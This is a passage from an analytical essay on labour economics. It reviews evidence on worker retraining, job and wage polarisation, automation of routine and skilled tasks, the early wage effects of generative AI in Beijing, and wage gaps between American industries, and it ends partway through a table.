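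That conclusion may not apply to cleaners or kitchen workers. Before their accidents, the retrained workers earned only slightly less than the median full-time worker in Denmark. A cleaner would give up less pay to study and might gain more from a new job, but might also find a degree harder. The workers who retrained because they had access had better school grades and better-educated parents than other injured workers. The comparison also leaves out people without a vocational qualification, although nearly a third of the injured workers had only basic schooling.

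An admission rule separated the carpenter from the gardener, so a barrier can exist even between workers with similar skills. But the degree taught new skills as well as providing a qualification, and we can't tell from the study which of the two employers were paying for.

Lack of information and distance also kept some workers from retraining. Only 6 per cent of injured workers aged 40 to 50 retrained, while Humlum and his co-authors estimate that about 39 per cent would have raised their lifetime income by doing so. That estimate is imprecise, but student counsellors and caseworkers told the researchers that many older workers didn't know which courses were open to them. An hour less travel to the nearest college was associated with a rise of three percentage points in the share who retrained.

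Denmark makes retraining unusually easy. Tuition is free, and injured workers could receive as much income support while studying as they would have in disability benefits. Yet Danish workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs generally did not go back to education. Automation is more like a layoff than an injury, since it removes a job but leaves the worker able to do other physical work. We should expect displaced machine operators to be less likely to retrain than injured carpenters, even if they are equally capable of it.

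### Short courses for low-paid Americans

Sector-based training prepares low-income adults for particular jobs that local employers want to fill, such as computer support. Programmes usually combine technical training with advice on workplace behaviour, help finding a job and support after the trainee starts work. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four evaluations of these programmes, covering 6,465 people. In each, researchers used a lottery to decide which eligible applicants got a place, so the winners and losers should have been similar at the start.

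The table uses their figures, except for the latest Year Up result, which comes from *Benefits That Last* (Fein and Dastrup, 2022). The gains are averages for everyone offered a place, including those who dropped out.

| Programme | Training | Early gain in earnings | Latest gain in earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | 2 to 32 weeks, in fields such as IT, healthcare and transport | 14% in year 2 | 12% in year 6 |
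| Year Up | Six months of classes and a six-month internship, mainly in IT and finance | 39% in year 2 | 28% after seven years |
| Project QUEST | One to three years at a community college, for healthcare jobs | 21% in year 6 | 15% in year 11 |

These are large effects for American training programmes, whose benefits often fade within a few years. The last figure for Project QUEST is the least certain because it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level (Arnold Ventures, *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial*).

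The WorkAdvance average combines very different results from four providers. Per Scholas, which trains people for IT jobs in New York, raised earnings by 31 per cent in the second and third years, while St. Nick's Alliance, which trained people for pest control and environmental clean-up, had almost no effect. In 2017 and 2018, about five to seven years after people joined, Per Scholas was the only provider with a statistically significant effect on average earnings.

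Most of the gain came from better jobs rather than more work. WorkAdvance increased the number of quarters in which people had any earnings by only 5 per cent, but it raised the share working in the field they had trained for from 21 to 45 per cent. Their occupations had average pay 19 per cent higher than those of the people who lost the lottery. At Per Scholas, the difference in occupational pay was 45 per cent. St. Nick's also moved people into its chosen field, but average pay in that field was about the same as elsewhere.

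Moving people into the target fields doesn't seem to explain the programmes' whole effect on earnings. Katz and his co-authors calculate that the move would have to raise earnings by about $10,500 a year to do so. Among people who lost the lottery, those who worked in the target fields earned only about $5,000 more than the others. The programmes may therefore also have helped people find better employers, or taught skills that raised earnings in other fields.

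Trainees earned less than the average pay of their new occupations, at least at first. In Denmark, too, retrained workers entered occupations whose average pay implied a 77 per cent rise, but their pay rose by only 25 per cent. Estimates based on occupational averages, such as the $11 an hour that Blair and his colleagues thought many workers could gain, therefore probably overstate what a newcomer would earn.

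The trials partly support the skill-barrier argument. Year Up and Per Scholas, which prepare people mainly for office and computer work, had some of the largest effects. But an older programme in Milwaukee, which trained people for construction, manufacturing and healthcare, raised earnings by more than a quarter with courses of only two to eight weeks. A later programme for manufacturing jobs in Illinois raised earnings by 28 per cent. Low-paid workers can therefore gain a lot from learning another physical skill, without moving into socio-cognitive work.

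Even the successful trainees mostly earned far less than the highest-paid workers. In the second and third years, people who lost the Per Scholas lottery earned about $15,800 a year on average, and those who won earned about $20,600. Winning raised the share earning more than $30,000 from 18 to 27 per cent. These averages include people without jobs, but they suggest that a 15-week course more often leads to a somewhat better job than to a highly paid one. This may be why the American courses could be so much shorter than the Danish degrees.

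It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from new skills, because programme staff know local employers and can vouch for applicants whom a firm might otherwise ignore. Two WorkAdvance providers initially tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before training them. They largely gave this up because they thought the results were poor, and their later participants, who nearly all trained first, seemed to gain more. This suggests that contacts alone were not enough, but participants were not randomly assigned to the two approaches, and the difference in gains could be due to chance.

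Short courses seem to pay very well, yet employers don't provide more of them. Katz and his colleagues suggest that firms hold back because a trained worker can leave for a competitor, which then benefits without having paid for the training. Many low-paid workers can't afford the training themselves or don't know which course to choose, so they may lack a skill for years even though they could learn it in a few months.

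### Who gets into the trials

The lottery allows a fair comparison only among people who qualified to enter it. Applicants had to read and do mathematics at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, depending on the programme, and some needed a high-school diploma. They might also have to pass a drug test and attend interviews and information sessions, which tend to put off less motivated people. Year Up was especially selective.

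Most of the people who got through were out of work when they applied, and more than three quarters were Black or Hispanic. At the WorkAdvance sites, between 10 and 40 per cent had a criminal conviction, according to CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's research clearinghouse. But almost all had finished high school or an equivalent, and they were probably better at reading and mathematics than most people in programmes for the poor.

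Hosseinioun and her colleagues placed reading and reasoning among the general skills at the base of their skill map. The programmes chose people who already had enough of these skills and taught them more specialised ones. The trials therefore show that some low-paid workers are ready for better jobs after a short course. They provide little evidence about workers who struggle to read a training manual, whose skills are most likely to hold them back.

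Good results may also be hard to repeat elsewhere. Social Programs That Work's *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*, updated in November 2025, rates Per Scholas one step below the top tier, which usually means a trial at another site still needs to confirm the result. Project QUEST's evidence comes only from healthcare training in San Antonio. Three newer trials of health training found no detectable gain in earnings over three years. In those trials, people who lost the lottery for a place got almost as much training elsewhere, and the programmes seem to have prepared people for lower-paid jobs than Project QUEST did.

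Trainees can also take jobs that other applicants would have filled. If a Per Scholas graduate gets a computer-support job this way, the trial's estimate includes the graduate's gain but may leave out the other applicant's loss. Katz and his co-authors expect this to be a small problem where employers are short of workers. They cite a French experiment in which job-search help harmed other job seekers when unemployment was high, but not when it was low.

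### Swedish workers in declining occupations

Trials of training follow people who volunteer for it. *Individual consequences of occupational decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to everyone in a shrinking occupation, using records covering the whole Swedish population. The researchers used old employment forecasts to identify declines that workers couldn't have expected, and compared people in the declining occupations with similar people in others. The records included measures of cognitive and other skills, so the comparison doesn't simply reflect weaker workers choosing occupations with poor prospects.

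From 1986 to 2013, workers in declining occupations lost no more than 2 to 5 per cent of average total earnings, or roughly 7 to 17 months' pay over the 28 years. The loss came partly from lower pay while in work and partly from working fewer years, with more time spent unemployed or retraining.

The loss is much smaller than in the three-group economy with no movement between jobs, where automation halves the routine wage. Most Swedish workers must have found some way to adjust. Some could have gone to similar jobs or stayed in an occupation that was shrinking slowly, so they didn't necessarily move into cognitive work. The comparison would also miss part of the harm if displaced workers pushed down pay in the other occupations.

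Workers who started at the bottom of their own occupation's pay scale lost considerably more than average. They weren't necessarily low-paid by national standards, because the worst-paid printer may earn more than the best-paid cleaner. Cortes found a similar pattern in the United States, where the lowest earners in routine jobs were the least likely to move up.

Skill maps can't explain this difference, because they describe occupations rather than individual workers. Workers' own skills could still be the reason, but so could their health, where they live or how employers judge them. Sweden's results may also be better than those of a country that offers displaced workers less support.

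### When employers have to compete

Low-paid workers can also get a rise without learning new skills. Suppose one restaurant pays its cooks $14 an hour and another pays $17 for the same work. A cook at the first restaurant may stay because vacancies are rare or looking for another job takes time. When the second restaurant is short of staff, the cook can move and earn $3 an hour more. The first restaurant must then raise its pay to keep its other cooks.

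Something like this seems to have happened in the United States after the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic. In *The Unexpected Compression*, Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) report that wages at the bottom rose fast enough to offset about a third of the growth in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles since around 1980. Low wages grew fastest in states where employers found it hardest to fill jobs. Young workers without a college education also became more likely to leave low-paying employers, and the wage gains were concentrated among workers who changed employer.

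Workers who change employer may also change occupation. A cook could move to another restaurant, or to a warehouse, where they might learn new skills. *The Unexpected Compression* describes the new jobs as better paid and possibly more productive, which could be true of either move, so the finding doesn't establish how much of the gain came from changing occupation. Still, it is unlikely that enough low-paid workers acquired new skills within two or three years to explain such a large change.

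*Unexpected Compression*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Autor, mentions other possible causes. Office workers may have received flexible hours and remote work in place of higher pay, and Long COVID may have reduced the number of people available to work. The first would mean that the wage gap narrowed more than the gap in overall job rewards.

Most of the narrowing in wage gaps has lasted. Dube found in *The Wage Compression that Persisted* that low wages were still much higher relative to middle and high wages in November 2025 than in 2019. Adjusting for workers' age, education and gender made the pattern stronger, so it doesn't simply reflect a change in who had jobs. But after inflation, wages at the 10th percentile hardly grew during 2025, and Dube warns that the gains could shrink if employers hire less.

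This shows that pay at the bottom depends on more than the skills of the people there, though it was not wage polarisation, because high wages did not rise relative to middle wages in the same way. A skill barrier may keep a cleaner out of accounting, but it doesn't determine how much of the value of cleaning goes to the cleaner. If the work is worth $20 an hour and the employer pays $16, competition could raise the wage to $20 without removing the barrier. It couldn't raise the cleaner's pay to an accountant's unless the value of cleaning also rose.

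The two causes can reinforce each other. A cleaner with the skills for office work can leave for an office job as well as for another cleaning firm, and so is better placed to ask for higher pay. Training could therefore raise some workers' pay even if they never changed occupation.

Dube describes wage growth that favours the lowest paid as rare between 1980 and 2016, except for a burst in the late 1990s. American job and wage polarisation appeared together in the 1990s, so competition between employers for workers may have caused some of the rise in the lowest wages that researchers attribute to technology.

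## Occupational wage trends and the two explanations

Between 1980 and 2007, American pay rose faster in the occupations that were worst and best paid in 1980 than in those between them. Erosa, Fuster and colleagues (2025) write in *Labor Market Polarization and Inequality* that this U-shaped pattern led economists to explain inequality by tasks rather than by skills alone.

Both explanations have to account for the curve of occupational wage growth. The routine-biased account has an initial advantage because economists designed it to explain changes over time, while skill maps mostly describe jobs at a single point in time. But several studies have found that the standard version of the routine-biased account fits American wages badly, and some economists doubt the usual interpretation of the curve.

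### Evidence that automation changed jobs and pay

In 2013, David Autor and David Dorn tested the routine-biased account by comparing local labour markets within the United States. Places that started with more routine jobs adopted computers faster. More of their less educated workers then moved into service jobs, and earnings grew at the top and bottom of the local pay scale. This is better evidence than a national trend because it links polarisation to the places where computers could replace the most work.

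*Explaining job polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014) found job polarisation across 16 western European countries between 1993 and 2010, and concluded that automation and offshoring together could explain much of it. In a 2011 working paper, Goos and colleagues had called the automation of routine tasks the most important cause and found that changes in wage-setting institutions mattered little. Automation and offshoring are hard to separate completely because the same jobs are often exposed to both. In their appendix, Goos and colleagues report a correlation of 0.46 between how routine an occupation is and how easily firms can move it abroad. Their study explains changes in employment rather than pay.

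The largest claim about pay comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*. They attribute between 50 and 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades to one pattern: pay fell behind for groups of workers who specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. In an online supplement, Acemoglu and Restrepo measure how exposed each group was with a formula that we can write as

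displacement(g) = Σ_i share(g, i) × [routine(g, i) / routine(i)] × fall(i)

Here share(g, i) is the fraction of group g's pay that comes from industry i. The ratio compares the group's reliance on routine jobs in that industry with that of the industry's workers overall. The last term is the proportional fall in workers' share of the industry's income, or the part of that fall that automation caused.

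Suppose the workers' share of income in car-making falls by 30 per cent. Suppose also that men who left school at 18 earn 20 per cent of their pay in that industry and rely on its routine jobs 1.5 times as much as the average car worker. Car-making then adds 0.20 × 1.5 × 0.30, or 9 per cent, to the group's displacement. If female graduates earn 2 per cent of their pay there and rely on its routine jobs half as much as average, it adds 0.3 per cent to theirs.

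Workers' share of an industry's income can also fall because firms gain market power or unions weaken. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the link between displacement and pay remained when they controlled for these changes and for other kinds of technology.

Their result suggests that something stopped displaced workers from spreading across the economy. If everyone could move freely, as in one version of the three-group economy, automation would reduce all wages equally and the exposed groups wouldn't fall behind. So the routine-biased account needs a barrier too, though not necessarily one of skill, since the displacement formula includes no measure of what workers can do.

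The 50 to 70 per cent figure also applies only to pay differences between groups, not to the large differences between people of the same age, sex and education. A fall in routine workers' pay isn't necessarily wage polarisation either, because it lowers the middle of the wage distribution relative to the bottom only if most routine workers are in the middle.

### Whether jobs polarised in the first place

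Hunt and Nunn sorted American workers, rather than occupations, into four bands by hourly wage, and adjusted the limits of each band only for inflation. From 1973 to 2018, the share of workers in the two middle bands fell steadily. The share in the top band rose a lot, while the share in the bottom band fell slightly. If displaced workers were crowding into the worst-paid jobs, we would expect the share in the bottom band to rise.

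Women have moved up since 1982, and the proportion of women in the bottom band fell considerably. Men moved down in the 1980s, when both upper bands shrank, and then up slightly between 1992 and 2003. Figures that combine men and women hide both the women's gains and the men's losses.

Because the bands' limits are fixed, general wage growth can lift workers out of the bottom band even while they fall further behind the middle. The bands therefore show whether people ended up in badly paid work, but not whether wages polarised. To test for polarisation, Hunt and Nunn also measured how far wages were from the median, and again found widening mainly in the upper half of the wage distribution.

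Hunt and Nunn also object to the timing. After adjusting for the change in occupation codes in 2000, they find that the share of employment in low-paid occupations rose only between 2002 and 2012. Computers, offshoring and the rise in wage inequality all came much earlier, so they conclude that automation can't have caused both rising inequality and job polarisation.

There are two possible replies. First, Hunt and Nunn accept that a growing share of workers without a college education had low-paid occupations, so rising education could have hidden a polarising force, though they say this would be difficult to test. Second, automation can change wages without increasing low-paid employment, as in the three-group economy when nobody can move. The timing is therefore a serious problem for the idea that clerks crowd into cleaning jobs, but less so for the idea that automation reduced the value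 of routine work.

In Europe, too, the result depends on which workers researchers count and how they rank jobs. A VoxEU article on employment from 1992 to 2015 calls polarisation a myth and describes Europe's job structure as upgrading. The researchers ranked occupations separately in each country, by income and by education, and included farm workers, the self-employed and civil servants. Goos and colleagues used one ranking for all countries and left out farming, teaching and public administration because the data seemed unreliable, though they say that including these sectors did not change their results qualitatively.

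Many farm jobs are badly paid, and their shrinking number offsets growth in low-paid services. Hunt and Nunn found that the low-paid share in the American data fell before 2000 when they included farm occupations.

Zilian, Zilian and Jäger (2021), in *Labour market polarisation revisited*, studied vacancies that Austrian employers registered with the public employment service from 2007 to 2017. They ranked the vacancies by the skill level of the occupation rather than by pay, and found a shift towards more skilled work with no sign of polarisation. However, the service lists only 40 to 60 per cent of Austrian vacancies, and its coverage improved over the period, so some of the apparent shift may come from employers registering more skilled jobs with it.

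### Technology that replaces skill within routine jobs

Danieli (2026), in *Skill-Replacing Technology and Bottom-Half Inequality*, accepts that American wages polarised but argues that the standard routine-biased account can't explain how. Routine workers are spread almost evenly across the bottom half of the pay scale. If machines reduced all their wages equally, low wages should have fallen along with middle ones. Instead, middle wages fell relative to low ones from the late 1980s. That relative fall stopped around 2000, although routine employment kept shrinking. Average pay in routine occupations also fell much less than we would expect from such a large drop in employment.

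Danieli argues that machines replaced the skill routine workers used, rather than the workers themselves. For example, cashiers once needed arithmetic, but tills now do the sums.

| Hourly pay of a cashier | Weak at arithmetic | Good at arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new tills | $10 | $15 |
| If technology reduces all routine pay by 10 per cent | $9 | $13.50 |
| If technology replaces arithmetic | $10 | $12 |

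In the last row, only the better-paid cashier loses. If $15 is a middle wage, middle wages fall relative to low wages. The cashier who is good at arithmetic has a stronger reason to leave for an office job that still rewards it, and someone with weaker skills can take the vacancy. Average pay in routine jobs need not fall much, because some of the less skilled workers may gain.

The same process can also explain why wage polarisation ended. As the more skilled workers leave routine jobs, those who remain are mostly low-paid. When technology replaces still more skill, it reduces low wages rather than middle ones, and the gap between the two can grow again.

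To test this, Danieli used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows American families over many years, to estimate

log(wage_ijt) = λ_jt + α_jt × θ_i + β_jt × experience²_it + error

for worker i in type of job j in year t. Here θ is the worker's lasting skill, λ is pay common to everyone in that type of job, and α is how much an extra unit of skill adds to pay. If machines hurt all routine workers equally, λ should fall in routine jobs and α should stay the same. If they replace skill, α should fall. Cortes's earlier model assumed that a worker's advantage over others in the same group of jobs stayed constant, so it couldn't detect such a fall.

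Danieli found that α in routine jobs fell sharply from the late 1980s and kept falling for more than two decades. The average skill of routine workers also declined, and by 2017 it was below that of workers in manual jobs such as cleaning.

A few years of wages give only a rough measure of one person's skill, so Danieli uses years of schooling to correct for the error. If workers have several skills, the estimate therefore applies mainly to those that go with schooling, a limitation that matters for the skill-barrier argument. Danieli also mentions machines replacing physical strength in factories, but a fall in the value of strength might not appear in these figures.

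Danieli estimates that skill replacement can explain 93 per cent of these wage trends. The estimate comes from breaking down the skewness of log wages, a measure of how lopsided their distribution is. About 78 per cent of the rise in skewness came from pay becoming more equal within low-paid occupations relative to high-paid ones, mostly because pay gaps within routine jobs narrowed.

That is good evidence that the important changes happened within occupations. It is less conclusive about technology's role, since a higher minimum wage could also narrow pay gaps within low-paid jobs. Skewness is also an imperfect measure of wage polarisation, because it can rise when top wages pull away even if the bottom doesn't gain on the middle. But Danieli notes that skewness rose as American wages polarised.

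*Expertise* (2025), by David Autor and Neil Thompson, helps explain why automation raises pay in some occupations and lowers it in others. Wages rose and employment fell in occupations where automation removed the less expert tasks, because fewer people could do the remaining work. The opposite happened where it removed expert tasks. Two equally routine occupations can therefore have opposite wage trends.

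These studies bring the routine-biased account closer to the skill-barrier argument, because in both, pay depends on the skills a job still needs. They also suggest how automation could create a barrier. A cashier who no longer does arithmetic loses practice in a skill that office jobs require. Cashiers would then be further from office work on a skill map than in 1980, but that distance would not be the original cause of their low pay.

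### What average pay leaves out

The U-shaped curve shows average pay, which can rise in an occupation even if newcomers would not gain by entering it. Suppose three lawyers earn $30, $40 and $50 an hour, and the best-paid one becomes a star and earns $80. Average pay rises by 25 per cent, but two of the three earn the same as before. An average also changes when people leave. If two clerks earn $15 and $25 and the first one quits, average pay rises from $20 to $25 without anyone getting a raise.

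Erosa and colleagues tried to separate these effects from changes in the price of skill, which is the pay for a fixed amount of skill in an occupation. In their model, each worker has a different productivity in each of nine occupations and chooses between them based on pay and personal taste. They fitted the model to the wages of American men aged 25 to 61 in 1976–85 and again in 2006–15.

Changes in skill prices explained some of the shifts in employment, but not the pattern of average wages. If only skill prices had changed, wage changes would have been negatively correlated with the actual ones, and inequality would have fallen modestly. Nearly all of the actual rise in inequality came from growing differences in productivity between people in the same occupation, especially at the top of the best-paid occupations.

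Automation may still have changed demand for routine work. Erosa and colleagues found large changes in demand for different occupations, but concluded that average pay is a poor guide to them. This is compatible with Cortes's finding that the pay attached to routine jobs fell relative to service work, if changes in who does each job and in how unequally it pays them kept that fall from showing up in average pay.

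The model treats any unexplained difference in pay between two people in the same occupation as a difference in productivity, even if it comes from a generous employer or a lucky bonus rather than ability. The result is therefore clearer evidence of where inequality grew than of why it grew.

The model also provides an indirect test of whether a rising skill barrier caused the trend. If the skills for physical and cognitive work had been growing more different, being good at one kind of job should have become a weaker sign of being good at the other. Erosa and colleagues let these correlations change between the two periods, and the changes had little effect on pay or employment. This counts against a rising barrier as the cause of the American trend, but nine broad occupations may be too few to detect one. The skill-barrier argument also centres on people such as an assembly worker who loses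 a job in mid-career, and the model omits their short-run problems by design.

The size of the trend is in dispute as well. By Hunt and Nunn's estimate, differences between occupations account for only 14 per cent of the growth in American wage inequality. Erosa and colleagues put the figure at 58 per cent, and at 45 per cent when they count only the smooth U-shaped part. They cover different people and years, but part of the gap probably comes from how they measure average pay. Erosa and colleagues take the logarithm of the average wage, whereas the usual method averages the logarithms. If log wages in an occupation follow a bell curve, then

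log(average wage) = average log wage + variance of log wages / 2

When the variance within an occupation rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the left side rises by 0.1, or about 10 per cent in pay, although the typical worker earns no more. Some of the 58 per cent may therefore be inequality within occupations that is measured as a difference between them. The right figure depends on the question, but neither shows how much a worker would gain by changing occupation.

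### Complex work and educated workers

Caines, Hoffmann and Kambourov (2017), in *Complex-Task Biased Technological Change and the Labor Market*, argue that economists have been measuring the wrong feature of jobs. They combined 35 O*NET ratings, including originality, inductive reasoning and complex problem solving, into a complexity score for each occupation. They called the top third complex and the rest simple. The table shows how American men's jobs changed from 1980 to 2005.

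| Type of occupation | Growth in real hourly pay | Share of hours worked, 1980 | Share of hours worked, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and routine | 12% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| Simple and nonroutine | 12% | 46.6% | 42.6% |
| Complex | 43% | 34.6% | 40.5% |

(Caines and colleagues report pay growth as differences in logarithms, which convert to these percentages.)

Among simple jobs, pay grew equally slowly whether or not the work was routine. Caines and colleagues suggest that this is because machine operators and lorry drivers compete for the same jobs. When machines replace operators, some of them become drivers, and pay falls in both occupations. On this view, automation can lower workers' pay even if no machine can do their tasks, when many other people could do their jobs.

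A regression across 310 occupations gives the same result. After Caines and colleagues adjusted for pay in 1980 and for workers' education, age, sex, race and family circumstances, log wages grew by 0.35 more in the most complex occupation than in the least complex, which is about 41 per cent more pay. The difference between the most and least routine occupations was 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.10. A large negative effect of routineness is therefore unlikely among jobs of equal complexity.

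This supports one part of the skill-barrier argument, since pay grew most in jobs that require reasoning and communication, and not everyone can do those jobs. But this study classes the work of many mechanics and craft workers as complex, although the 2018 skill map would put much of it on the physical side. The important division here is between simple and complex work, rather than between physical and cognitive work. This fits Hosseinioun and colleagues' finding that general skills predict pay better than the balance between the two clusters does.

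If pay rises steadily with complexity, however, the simplest jobs should fall furthest behind, with no upturn at the bottom of the curve. *Skill-Biased Technical Change and Labor Market Polarization* (Sevinc, 2017) suggests a way to reconcile the two patterns. Across 322 American occupations from 1980 to 2010, Sevinc found U-shaped growth in pay and employment only when ranking occupations by wage. When Sevinc ranked them by the share of college-educated workers, growth in both rose steadily from bottom to top. Ranking them by scores on an aptitude test or by measures of training gave similar results.

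The two rankings differ because low pay was a poor guide to skill in 1980. Service workers were often more skilled than people in many supposedly middle-skill jobs. For example, a hotel receptionist might have earned less than a machine operator in 1980 but had more schooling. If pay then grew faster for people with more schooling, the receptionist's wage would catch up with the operator's. A ranking by pay would show this as faster wage growth at the bottom than in the middle, while a ranking by schooling would show it as faster growth for the more educated worker.

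Sevinc also found that wages in low-paid occupations in 1980 reflected working conditions, such as long hours and exposure to hazards, more closely than education. This is awkward for both explanations, because the skill-barrier argument tends to treat the worst-paid workers as the least skilled and the routine-biased account usually treats middle-paid jobs as middle-skilled. Some of the wage growth in low-paid occupations may have gone to workers who were already more skilled than their wages suggested.

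### A regression that would compare the explanations

To set the two explanations against each other, we could estimate

growth in log wage(j) = a + b₁ × R(j) + b₂ × C(j) + b₃ × D(j) + error

Here R measures how routine occupation j is, C is its cognitive share, and D is the average distance between its skills and those of well-paid occupations.

| | Routineness | Cognitive share | Distance from well-paid jobs |
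|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | High | High | Short |
| Machine operator | High | Low | Long |
| Cleaner | Low | Low | Long |

If only routineness matters, b₁ is negative, clerks and operators have equally weak wage growth, and cleaners' wages grow faster than theirs. If distance matters more, b₃ is negative and clerks' wages grow faster than operators' or cleaners'.

But b₃ could be zero even if the barrier is real, as long as its height didn't change. So the regression also needs the product of routineness and distance, R × D. A negative coefficient on it would mean that automation hurt workers more the further they were from better jobs, so that operators lost more than clerks. This would be the best evidence that the two explanations work together.

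The regression would need another term for crowding, because displaced operators who become cleaners can reduce cleaners' pay. That term would measure how much routine work had disappeared in the occupations whose workers most often move into cleaning.

Caines and colleagues estimated part of this equation. They included routineness, used complexity instead of the cognitive share, and had no measure of distance. Their results suggest that b₁ would be close to zero, but they can't show whether b₃ or the combined term would be negative.

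The main practical problem is that the measures overlap, as they did in Frank's regressions. Economists usually calculate an occupation's routine intensity as

log(routine tasks) − log(manual tasks) − log(abstract tasks)

As Goos and colleagues explain, abstract tasks here are mathematics and the planning and direction of work. These are mostly socio-cognitive skills, so an occupation that needs more of them gets a lower routine score. A negative correlation between routineness and cognitive share therefore results partly from how the score is constructed.

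How much this matters depends on which measures are used. A correlation of r between two variables multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1 / (1 − r²). At the −0.88 implied by Frank's figures, the variance is 4.4 times as large, so a study would need more than four times as many occupations to be as precise as one with uncorrelated measures, and the data contain only a few hundred. In the study by Caines and colleagues, the correlation between routine intensity and complexity was only −0.32, which increases the variance by about 11 per cent, so their regression could distinguish the two.

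Distance from well-paid occupations would be harder to separate from cognitive share. Most well-paid occupations need a lot of socio-cognitive skill, so any occupation with a low cognitive share is likely to be far from them. The most useful cases would be exceptions, such as skilled trades that pay well and are close to other physical jobs.

Any of these scores could also be a proxy for education. Suppose pay growth depends only on the share of graduates in an occupation, with an effect of 0.5. If the graduate share tends to be 8 percentage points higher when the cognitive share is 10 points higher, a regression that leaves out education will give the cognitive share an effect of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Sevinc's results make this a real risk, because pay grew faster toward the top of almost any ranking that put educated workers there.

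Controlling for education helps, and complexity still predicted pay growth when Caines and colleagues did so. But if people acquire socio-cognitive skills mainly at college, this control also removes much of what the skill-barrier argument is about.

Caines and colleagues used O*NET ratings from 2015 to explain pay growth between 1980 and 2005. A secretary who typed letters in 1980 might have been organising events by 2015, so a late rating could treat the result of automation as a permanent feature of the job. This is less of a concern because Caines and colleagues report similar results with the older Dictionary of Occupational Titles.

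Even a score measured early can't explain why a trend starts or stops, because it is the same in every year. If an occupation's pay stopped falling behind around 2000, the score could account for this only if its effect on pay changed around then. Researchers should therefore estimate the regression separately for each decade and check whether the effect of routineness or distance changed when new technology arrived.

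### Whether recent changes fit either explanation

Job polarisation seems to have ended in the United States. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers report that employment has recently grown in highly paid occupations and declined in low-paid and middle-paid ones. Growth in low-paid service jobs has stalled, which doesn't fit a simple account in which displaced workers keep moving into the lowest-paid jobs. Wages in those jobs also rose after the pandemic, when employers had to compete for staff.

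Employment totals can't show whether this change fits the skill-barrier argument, because that depends on how many of the new well-paid jobs went to young graduates. The same is true of the earlier growth of Britain's best-paid occupations.

Generative AI is a harder test for the routine-biased account because it can do many well-paid cognitive tasks that earlier computers could not. If it replaces workers in programming and data analysis, it could reduce wages at the top instead of in the middle. The account could still be right that technology replaces workers in certain tasks, but those tasks would no longer be the routine ones.

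He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, found early signs of this in about 5 million job postings from 2018 to 2024. They used five AI models to judge which tasks generative AI could do, and calculated how exposed each neighbourhood's jobs were in 2018. They checked whether pay changed more in exposed neighbourhoods after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

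In neighbourhoods where exposure was one standard deviation higher, advertised pay was about 14 per cent lower after the release than it would otherwise have been. The estimated fall was 17.5 per cent in 2023 and about 10 per cent in 2024, although the 2024 estimate was not statistically significant. The pay gap between more and less exposed neighbourhoods in 2020 and 2021 did not differ significantly from the gap in 2022. The fall was larger where education levels were higher.

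He and colleagues suggest that AI made skilled tasks such as coding and copywriting easier, so that more people could do them. This is similar to Danieli's explanation of routine jobs, but for professional work. This change would narrow the wage gap between the top and the middle, which is the opposite of wage polarisation.

The evidence is inconclusive. Average pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and many of these places depend on technology and finance firms. He and colleagues adjusted for China's restrictions on technology companies, the pandemic and the property slump, but these could have affected pay in ways the controls did not capture. ChatGPT was not officially available in mainland China, so a large effect within a year would be surprising. A second method gave a similar result but failed a check for earlier differences in wage trends.

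They also attribute part of the fall to educated workers crowding into the exposed areas. But job postings record what employers want rather than who applies, so a growing share of skilled postings is weak evidence that too many skilled people were competing for the work.

The Beijing results are consistent with the premiums employers offer for AI skills, because someone who learns to use AI may earn more than a colleague who doesn't, even while the technology reduces pay for the occupation as a whole.

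The best way to test the skill-barrier argument is to see who enters cognitive work if AI makes it easier. Suppose warehouse workers can write acceptable business reports with AI's help. If many of them then get office jobs and the pay gap shrinks, a lack of skill was probably holding them back. If employers still hire only graduates, the lack of a degree was more likely the obstacle.

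## Wage gaps between industries

Stephany and Teutloff apply the skill-barrier argument to industries as well as occupations. Wage gaps between American industries have widened since the 1990s, and this accounts for most of the rise in earnings inequality over that time. But industries can pay different wages for the same work, so differences in skill may explain only part of the gap.

### A few industries account for most of the change

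*Industries, Mega Firms, and Increasing Inequality* (Haltiwanger, Hyatt and Spletzer, 2022) uses the earnings reports that employers send to state unemployment insurance offices. The data cover private-sector workers aged 20 to 60, at firms with at least 20 employees, in 18 states with about 44 per cent of American employment. The variance of these workers' log annual earnings rose from 0.794 in 1996–2002 to 0.915 in 2012–2018.

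| Where earnings differ | Increase in variance | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Between industries | 0.075 | 62% |
| Between firms in the same industry | 0.028 | 23% |
| Within firms | 0.018 | 15% |

These shares describe the growth of inequality rather than its level. Pay differences within firms still account for most inequality at any one time, and made up 58 per cent of it in the later period.

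Hunt and Nunn attributed only 14 per cent of the growth in wage inequality to differences between occupations, so industries seem to matter much more. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because they studied a longer period and used survey data. Haltiwanger and colleagues also found a large role for industry in the Current Population Survey, but only after replacing its industry codes with more detailed ones from employers' records and allowing for which workers each industry employs.

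Thirty of the 301 industries, employing 39 per cent of workers, account for 98 per cent of the growth in inequality between industries. Nineteen are high-paying, such as software publishing and oil extraction, and eleven are low-paying, such as restaurants and clothing stores. In more than half of the high-paying industries, scientific and technical workers are over five times as common as in the average industry, according to *Shifting Employment and Earnings, and US Earnings Inequality* (2022), a summary by NBER, the research organisation that issued the study. The table shows the five industries that contributed most.

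| Industry | Typical earnings, relative to the average | Change in relative earnings | Change in share of jobs (percentage points) | Share of the growth in inequality between industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.48 times | −3% | +2.0 | 17% |
| General merchandise stores | 0.58 times | −5% | +1.5 | 7% |
| Other information services | 2.2 times | +101% | +0.3 | 6% |
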